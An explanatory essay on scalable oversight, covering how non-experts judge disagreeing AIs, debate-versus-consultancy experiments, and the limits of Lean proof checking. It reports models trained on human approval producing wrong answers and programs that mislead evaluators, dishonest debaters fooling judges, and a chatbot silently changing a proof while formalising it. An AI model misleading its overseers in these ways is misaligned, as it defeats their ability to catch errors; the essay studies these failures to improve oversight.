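In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. The novice could try to settle the issue directly, but even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a sceptical reply to Goldman, calls this "extremely unpromising". Goldman instead identified five sources of evidence about the experts themselves: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these sources are much weaker in a debate between two copies of one AI.

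Novices can seldom check an expert's technical premises, but they can watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman warns against relying on quickness and polish, which a well-coached witness can also have. In a debate between two copies of one AI, both know the same things, so a better performance can't come from greater expertise. The performance may still be informative, because the more successful copy probably had the side that was easier to defend. But that is evidence of the truth only if true answers are easier to defend before this particular judge, as debate's supporters hope.

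The value of other experts' agreement depends on their independence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and proves that their agreement adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who agrees 80% of the time, whether or not the guru is right, therefore adds no evidence either. Agreement between copies of an AI is slightly better evidence, because a model's replies vary at random between runs and a second copy may avoid the first one's mistake. But the copies will probably all make an error that comes from their training, so agreement among even a thousand of them adds little evidence.

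Qualified appraisers and credentials don't help much either. A third copy asked to assess the other two has the same blind spots. Test results are the closest thing an AI has to a credential, and both copies have the same results.

A novice can learn a lot about human experts from their interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can use that difference without knowing any oncology. But two AI debaters have the same interest in winning, so this doesn't help a novice choose between them. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do when every expert may be biased or have interests that differ from the novice's, and suggests that this may be our usual situation.

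Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that other people don't.

Track records are also the most useful source for judging an AI. Two copies of a model share one record, so it can't help anyone choose between them, but it can show how far to trust the model in general. Track records are weaker evidence about questions whose answers never become public, and an AI would have a perfect record even if it behaved well only when people could check it.

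### When a warning sign is worth having

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an AI answers 80% of questions correctly. When someone repeats a question in a fresh conversation, the AI contradicts itself in 40% of the cases where its first answer was wrong and in 10% of the cases where it was right. Out of 100 questions, this gives:

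| Second reply | First answer right | First answer wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Agrees with the first | 72 | 12 | 86% |

A contradiction should therefore lower the person's confidence in the first answer from 80% to 50%, and a consistent reply should raise it to about 86%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

odds of error after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if wrong ÷ chance of the sign if right)

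The odds of an error before seeing the sign are 20 to 80, or 1/4, and the fraction in brackets is 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 1, so the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If the fraction were 1, the sign would not change the odds, however alarming it looked. Goldman's condition for a second expert is also that this fraction must differ from 1. The condition applies to asking an AI again in a fresh conversation, which amounts to consulting a copy of the first expert.

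Discarding every contradicted answer removes eight wrong answers and eight right ones, and leaves twelve wrong ones accepted. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

A contradiction becomes weaker evidence of an error as the AI improves, even if contradictions still follow 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the AI is right 98% of the time, 1,000 answers include 20 wrong ones, of which 8 lead to contradictions, and 980 right ones, of which 98 lead to contradictions. More than 90% of the contradictions are then false alarms, and anyone who has to investigate them may stop bothering.

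Training can make self-contradiction useless as a sign of error. Suppose human raters mark the AI down for contradicting itself, and the developer trains it on their ratings until it contradicts only 10% of its wrong answers, the same rate as for its right ones. The person's confidence should then stay at 80% whether or not the second reply contradicts the first.

If training lowers the rate of contradiction for wrong answers to 5%, a contradiction becomes a sign that the first answer was right. Out of 100 questions, the AI now contradicts itself on nine, and its first answer was right on eight of those. Someone who still treats contradictions as a sign of error will reject the AI's most reliable answers. The other signs that a moderator looks for, such as evasive replies and shifting definitions, can fail in the same way.

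### Jurors and flawed science

Juries face Goldman's problem whenever experts disagree in court. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court called opposing experts an effective safeguard against junk science. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett investigated why the safeguard had failed in earlier research.

In one experiment, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called a scientific expert, whose research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution either called no expert, called one who gave standard testimony, or called one who discussed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read testimony from an opposing expert gave more guilty verdicts, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the opposing expert discussed methods. The opposing expert had made jurors more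 sceptical of all the expert testimony without making them better at spotting the flaws.

General scepticism of this kind doesn't make the claims people accept any more likely to be sound. Suppose half of all expert testimony is sound, and jurors accept 80% of it whether it is sound or not. An opposing expert then makes them more cautious, and they accept only 50% of each kind. They accept less unsound testimony than before, but it still makes up half of what they accept.

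The jurors showed some sensitivity to flaws. When the opposing expert had discussed methods, they rated a study with a control group slightly higher than one without, though the difference was only marginally significant. In another experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking rated a study higher when it had a control group. Levett also cites evidence that training can improve people's judgement of scientific quality.

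Reading a transcript is a weak test of what an overseer could do, because the jurors couldn't ask questions and the experts had only a limited chance to respond to each other. But the experiment does show why we can't conclude that people noticed errors unless their trust in wrong answers fell more than their trust in right ones.

### Training away the signs of error

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to notice. They trained two small models, one to answer two-choice questions about long stories and one to write programs. They ran the story training twice, each time with a different reward model (a model that predicts human approval).

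People then judged outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the story answers had the story in front of them but only three minutes to decide. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The table shows how often they approved outputs that were actually wrong:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
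| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate, but people now missed many more of their errors. The people judging programs spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

Before training, the model might begin an argument for a wrong answer by defending choice A and end by defending choice B, which a reader could notice without understanding the story. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, and their tangled structure made them harder to read. In one example, its wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of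 the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but the evaluator recognized that it was wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for this experiment and dispute its conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems. A tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

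When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, complete stories and the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

The criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about how developers normally train chatbots, but the experiment is still informative about oversight by non-experts. A reward model without access to the story is in much the same position as a judge who can't evaluate the answer. Chandna and colleagues' solution was to supply the missing text, which wouldn't help a judge who lacks skill rather than information.

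### Saying "I don't know"

Even people who have doubts may not act on them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let people decline to answer. Some people could consult an AI. The researchers chose questions that this AI nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it couldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

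In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with AI replies recorded in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. When nobody stood to win or lose money, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. But in the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

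People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so it must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, not just filled gaps in people's knowledge.

Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. In one experiment, people gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, and every question came with a reminder of this. Those with access to the AI then consulted it less often, and they declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People with the same incentives but no AI declined 41% of the time. In a final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people were again much less willing to decline.

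These results are a problem for any method that relies on the overseer to withhold judgement, including Bowman's rule that a judge should stay at 50–50 until fully satisfied. But the participants were untrained people answering trivia for very small sums, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people are equally reluctant to decline when the AI is usually right. Overseers might keep more of their doubts if they had to write them down before seeing the AI's answer, but the study didn't test that either.

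### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reader might reject the claim that the pilot is greedy because the AI defending it wrote a shorter argument. The verdict would be right, but distrusting the shorter argument would give the wrong verdict on the next story if the honest AI wrote less. If an experiment scores only verdicts, researchers can't distinguish this reader from one who noticed the line about the fever.

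*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets for telling such cases apart. They cover subjects including medicine, mathematics, law and programming, and contain long solutions to hard questions. Some solutions are correct and others are flawed, and experts have marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones. A judge must decide whether each solution is flawed and, if so, explain what is wrong with it. A language model then compares the judge's explanation with the expert's.

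In one programming task, every argument gives the right verdict about a program but the wrong reason for it. For example, an argument might be that a program doesn't work because of a certain line, when the program is broken but that line is fine. The judge has to reject the explanation even though the conclusion is true.

Suppose a judge rejects 80 out of 100 flawed solutions but names the real error in only 30 of them. The judge rejected the other 50 for some other reason, perhaps clumsy wording or an unfamiliar method. A more capable AI could stop writing clumsily without getting any more answers right, and the judge would then accept many of those 50 solutions.

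When judges do worse on harder questions, the debates may be more difficult to follow, or the debaters may have stopped pointing out real errors because false accusations work just as well. The second explanation is more worrying, because training would then no longer reward honesty. Researchers can tell which is happening by checking whether the debaters' accusations match errors that experts have marked.

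Where several experts described an error, *FindTheFlaws* uses only one description for scoring, so a judge who finds a different but real problem may get no credit. The datasets also can't include errors that no expert would recognise, because experts have to mark the errors.

### When a few checks make things worse

In one experiment, AI judges that could check some of the facts did worse than those that couldn't check any. The experiment used descriptions of three fictional continents, each about a page long, and 106 questions about their politics and history. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, read the relevant description and debated each question three times, with one of them defending the wrong answer. The judge couldn't see the description, but it could check particular statements from the debate by asking another AI that had the text. The judge was either the same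 70B model or a much smaller 8B one.

| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

When the larger judge could make two checks, the dishonest debater won about 30 of 318 debates, compared with six when the judge couldn't check anything. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, though this test covered only 39 debates.

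In some debates, the judge asked the fact-checker about a statement by the honest debater that was essentially true, and the fact-checker answered "no". For example, one judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text showed that it had paid, but not whether there was a dispute. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but its "no" made the honest debater seem dishonest. This kind of mistake accounted for about 60% of the cases where checking misled the larger judge.

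In other cases, the judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the fact-checker confirmed it, the judge concluded that the whole argument was better. This accounted for about 80% of the cases where checking misled the smaller judge. A reader could make the same mistake by confirming that the pilot counts the crates and concluding that he is greedy.

By Bayes' rule, a confirmed fact is evidence that a debater is honest only if honest debaters' statements pass the check more often than dishonest debaters' statements do. A dishonest debater can easily pass by making true statements that don't settle the question. A judge who can check a single sentence may give that sentence too much weight, whereas a judge who can't check anything has to weigh the arguments as a whole.

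A more careful fact-checker would probably prevent many of the errors of the first kind. Today's leading models are also much stronger than these judges and might choose better questions. The experiment shows that a few checks can be worse than none if the judge doesn't know what a check's result implies. It doesn't show that checking is generally harmful, and 20 checks apparently solved the problem.

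### What a proof checker leaves to the reader

Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to letting a non-expert verify an expert's work. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Someone who can't follow any of these proofs can still run the checker. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By Goldman's standards the appeal is well founded, because the checker has a long public record and no stake in the result.

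The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but the reader has to know whether that statement means what people think it means. This can be easy. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) examines a proof that Anthropic produced with AI. The theorem is a few lines of code stating that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A reader who remembers some school algebra and learns a few symbols can confirm that the code means this without looking at the proof.

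Other statements are easier to get wrong. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a Lean statement that looks like this conjecture but is trivially true. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, the result is zero. So if a statement expresses "two primes add up to 20" as "their sum minus 20 is zero", the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it. The proof correctly passed all six of the checks that Karazoupis ran, because the statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

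The order of words can also matter. "Some student is at least as tall as every student" means that the class has a tallest student. "For every student, some student is at least as tall" is true of any class, because each student is as tall as themselves. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a similar slip in translating a theorem about the maximum of a function. It reports that current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept the wrong version as readily as the right one. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* adds that a statement can rest on an assumption that nothing satisfies, and any conclusion follows from such an assumption.

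A written proof can also be wrong even when the theorem is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 when *x* is 0, although the expression equals 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A student checking their own proof this way could easily have concluded that it was right.

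Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding one in the Lean code. They don't dispute the theorem, which Lean has confirmed. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper should check that step separately.

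Translation is less reliable for incorrect claims, which are the ones overseers most need to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that Lean couldn't process, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system had automatically corrected it. An overseer who relies on an AI to translate a claim into a form they can check may therefore end up checking a corrected version instead of the original.

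### When noticing is enough

An overseer can learn how much to trust a warning sign by testing it on questions with known answers, if those questions resemble the ones that matter. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 200 such questions will include about 40 errors, which is enough to estimate the share of errors that show the sign to within about 15 percentage points. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the overseer needs about 2,000 questions for the same precision. The overseer would have to repeat the measurement whenever the developer retrains the AI, and the developer would have to avoid rewarding the AI for hiding the sign.

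Even a reliable warning is useful only to someone who can reject what it warns about. A company that suspects a program contains a hidden fault can refuse to run it without finding the fault. But a patient who needs treatment tonight can't refuse every drug, and may have good reason to doubt one without knowing which of the others would work.

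## Do non-experts judge better when AIs argue against each other?

A patient who doubts one AI's drug recommendation could ask a second AI to argue for a different drug. Supporters of debate predict that hearing both sides will help the patient choose. Researchers have tested this prediction on human judges by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, and with judges answering unaided. Judges have usually done better with debate than with consultancy. It is less clear whether they benefited from hearing the AIs respond to each other or simply from seeing evidence for both sides.

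### Arguments that added nothing

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read science-fiction stories and argue for one of two answers to a question. Each argument came with one to three short quotations. The researchers then gave 194 people 90 seconds per question to choose an answer. People always had the full story, and on some questions they also had both sides' quotations, either alone or with the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments didn't help.

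Those arguments never responded to each other, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time, the team picked 16 judges based on their performance in a trial run. They had up to five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. When judges saw only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges declined more often and were wrong about 13% of the time with or without the arguments.

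These experiments are weak tests of oversight because the judges could look at the story themselves and couldn't question anyone. But they are a good test of what arguments add to evidence, since the quotations were the same with or without the arguments.

### Stories the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and replaced the fixed essays with live argument. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to end the debate. In a consultancy, one person argued for a randomly chosen answer and could write twice as much per turn, so that the judge had about as much to read in each round as in a debate.

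Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimate that someone who had read the story would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was the honest debater overlooking useful evidence. In a third of the wrong verdicts in debates, judges had also stopped too soon, deciding after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could reply.

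Debate also improved calibration. Judges' final confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. On the scoring rule described earlier, which penalizes confident errors and deducts points for each extra round, they averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges would have scored −1 by answering 50–50 immediately, so on average they did worse with a consultancy than they would have without one.

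The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy protocol until June, and the participants changed over those months.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. As a debater, GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated itself. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges facing a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

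In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved the quality of debates between AIs. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive. A program marked which quotations were genuine. Transcripts were limited to 900 words under either protocol, so any advantage for debate couldn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

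Twenty-one people judged 47 questions and chose the correct answer about 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only a question and its two possible answers scored 60%, but on a different set of questions. AI judges were less accurate, scoring 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

The researchers ran each protocol in a static and an interactive form. In the static form, people read a finished transcript, and in static consultancies another AI had already asked the questions. In the interactive form, people asked their own questions. People judged better with debate than with consultancy in both forms, and they judged debates equally well whether or not they could ask questions.

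Khan and colleagues' judges were, if anything, underconfident about debates. In static debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, so debate doesn't reliably produce the same kind of calibration. But the two groups worked under different rules, and Khan and colleagues capped confidence at 95% and gave no feedback after training.

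AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The researchers varied persuasiveness by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from, without telling anyone which answers were correct. Extra drafts helped both debaters, but helped the honest one more. The researchers suggest that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate because chatbots already defend true answers well, so the extra effort mostly improved their defence of false ones. In a smaller test, human judges also did worse when weaker models debated.

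### Judges who lack skill

Kenton and colleagues tested judges who had less skill than the debaters, as well as judges who had less information. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and AI models of different strengths as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, including mathematics and logic.

Where nothing was hidden, whether judges did better with a debate than unaided depended on which model was judging. Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse after reading a debate. GPT-3.5 did slightly better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging two copies of itself, did worse. This would make sense if debate needs a judge weak enough to have something to learn but strong enough to follow the argument.

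Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a similar lower limit in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested much newer models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy only if the judge was capable enough. They were studying debate as a source of training rewards, so their judges had to label a stronger model's answer as right or wrong. In related experiments, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own positions, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges did at least as well when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible.

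The results also depend on which side the AI defends. In Kenton and colleagues' study, when an AI consultant argued alone for the answer it thought correct, judges mostly agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Judges were more accurate overall with the lone consultant on questions about an article they couldn't see, and about equally accurate with or without an opponent on the other tasks.

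*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to find out how people cope with a large gap in skill, which none of the evidence above shows. People who couldn't program chose between two answers about what a short program would output, after a debate or a consultancy. They could also search the web. If they could judge arguments about code, that would be some evidence that human experts could judge arguments about things no human understands.

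The researchers ran two pilots with five judges. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges answered correctly in eight of the ten debates in both pilots, and in ten of the consultancies in the first pilot and nine in the second. These samples are far too small to show that consultancy is better, but the AI consultants rarely misled the judges in these pilots.

One program counts the sentences that start with the word "I", so it returns zero for the text "Hello world". An AI assigned to argue that the answer was one claimed that the text met the condition "through a unique, conceptual logic". The judge, who couldn't read the program, concluded that the AI had no real justification. In other sessions, the dishonest AI admitted that its answer was implausible or argued for its opponent's answer.

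The team tried harder programs and a different model, Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side even without such a hint. On hard questions it defended the wrong answer more readily, but the honest debater also made many mistakes on those. The researchers also gave the dishonest debater a doctored record of the program running, which helped only a little.

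The researchers dropped the project because a test of oversight needs an AI that can mislead the judge. If a lone dishonest consultant can't do that, an opponent has nothing to correct. The judges also rarely used the search engine, and when they did, they sometimes searched for a variable name, which means nothing outside the program. Without an outside check, a more capable dishonest AI could have invented its own consistent rules for the programming language.

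### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have strong views about questions that matter, which they rarely do about the plot of an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued one side or both, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions during three rounds. Each judge gave an answer before and after these rounds.

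Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates, but went from 61% to 60% over 448 consultancies. The difference came mostly from judges with mainstream views, who improved from 64% to 71% with debate but fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, and neither was clearly better for them.

Debate helped the mainstream group mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers, which they did in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Holding mainstream views didn't make them good at judging specific claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and a confident consultant could talk them out of correct answers.

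Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.23, and clearly worse after consultancies, scoring 0.34.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in October 2026, on ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Each of the 507 participants judged one case. They first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, and said how confident they were. After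 reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioning a single copy, they chose again.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four switched from right to wrong. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran, a change this lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Yet average confidence rose more in the consultancy condition, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than in the debate condition, where it rose from 58 to 68.

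Judges were right more often when they were highly confident after a debate. When the researchers combined the debate condition with others in which people also read debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Confidence can therefore help in deciding which verdicts to trust, though about a quarter of the confident ones were wrong.

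In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the main condition. This could mean the debate changed their wider beliefs, but the result isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing.

### How much did people improve?

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to sound plausible and to fit a false general belief, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with and without that belief. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will naturally doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Accuracy among people who began with the false belief rose from 20%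 to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right.

The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group. If some of that gap was chance, some of the later improvement may be too, since people who are guessing can guess differently the second time. At the end, the groups were nine points apart, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The experiment shows that people improved after reading a debate and gives no sign that they improved after a consultancy, but it doesn't show that the debate group ended up more accurate than the consultancy group.

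Adding two other groups who read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone gives a better estimate. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after reading a debate, with 58 answers changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. This improvement of about ten points is smaller, but much less likely to be due to chance.

Another weakness is that no experts checked the statements, which the researchers wrote from reliable sources. Judging a single factual claim about an unfamiliar technology is also much simpler than following a long chain of reasoning.

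AI judges gained less than people did. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models barely changed or showed gains too small to be sure of. Three small open models all did worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn.

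The researchers gave AI judges true or false general beliefs by writing them into the models' instructions. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and falling from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told the models to revise their belief if the debate gave good reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

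### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' answers improved human accuracy more than letting them talk. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any human condition.

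Some of the gain from voting is simple arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, as the 324 people were, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups out of 72. The groups were also made up of the same people as the other debate results, so the voting results aren't separate evidence that debate works. In Khan and colleagues' debates, adding up several people's confidence raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%. This effect was larger because their judges were better to begin with.

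Other participants discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussing the debate with two AIs that argued for opposite answers didn't produce a reliable improvement either.

The result for panels of AI judges depended on the panel's makeup. The researchers gave some judges a true belief and the others a false one, and one side always outnumbered the other by a single judge. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels included five models from three companies, and each judge had a different demographic profile.

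After the judges had read the debate, the researchers looked at those in the minority and counted how many changed their minds during the discussion:

| Panel | Right, then gave up the correct answer | Wrong, then adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

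In uniform panels, a lone correct judge was more likely to give in than a lone mistaken one, even though the correct judges were on average more confident. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. The difference between the two kinds of panel is statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while that of uniform ones fell from 51% to 48%. Forcing a uniform panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

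Adding judges without adding variety had no reliable benefit, which fits Goldman's point that agreement among copies is weak evidence. But the diverse panels differed in both their models and their profiles, so it is unclear which made the difference.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The main results are below, rounded to the nearest percentage point. "Unaided" is the judge's accuracy without an AI's help or before hearing from one. Where two figures appear, they are for the consultancy and debate groups.

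| Study | Judges | What the judge lacked | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 people | Time to read the story | 75% (with quotations) | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
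| Kenton and colleagues | Four AIs | An article | Mostly below debate | Mostly below debate | Varied by judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four AIs | Skill, for three of them | Similar to debate | Below debate | Varied by judge |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | 5 people | Programming skill | Not tested | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people | Knowledge of the research | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
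| Carro and colleagues | 172 people | Knowledge of the technology | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Some skill | 84%, 85% | 77% | 79% |

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline, because half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer. Outperforming it doesn't show that debate is better than asking an ordinary chatbot.

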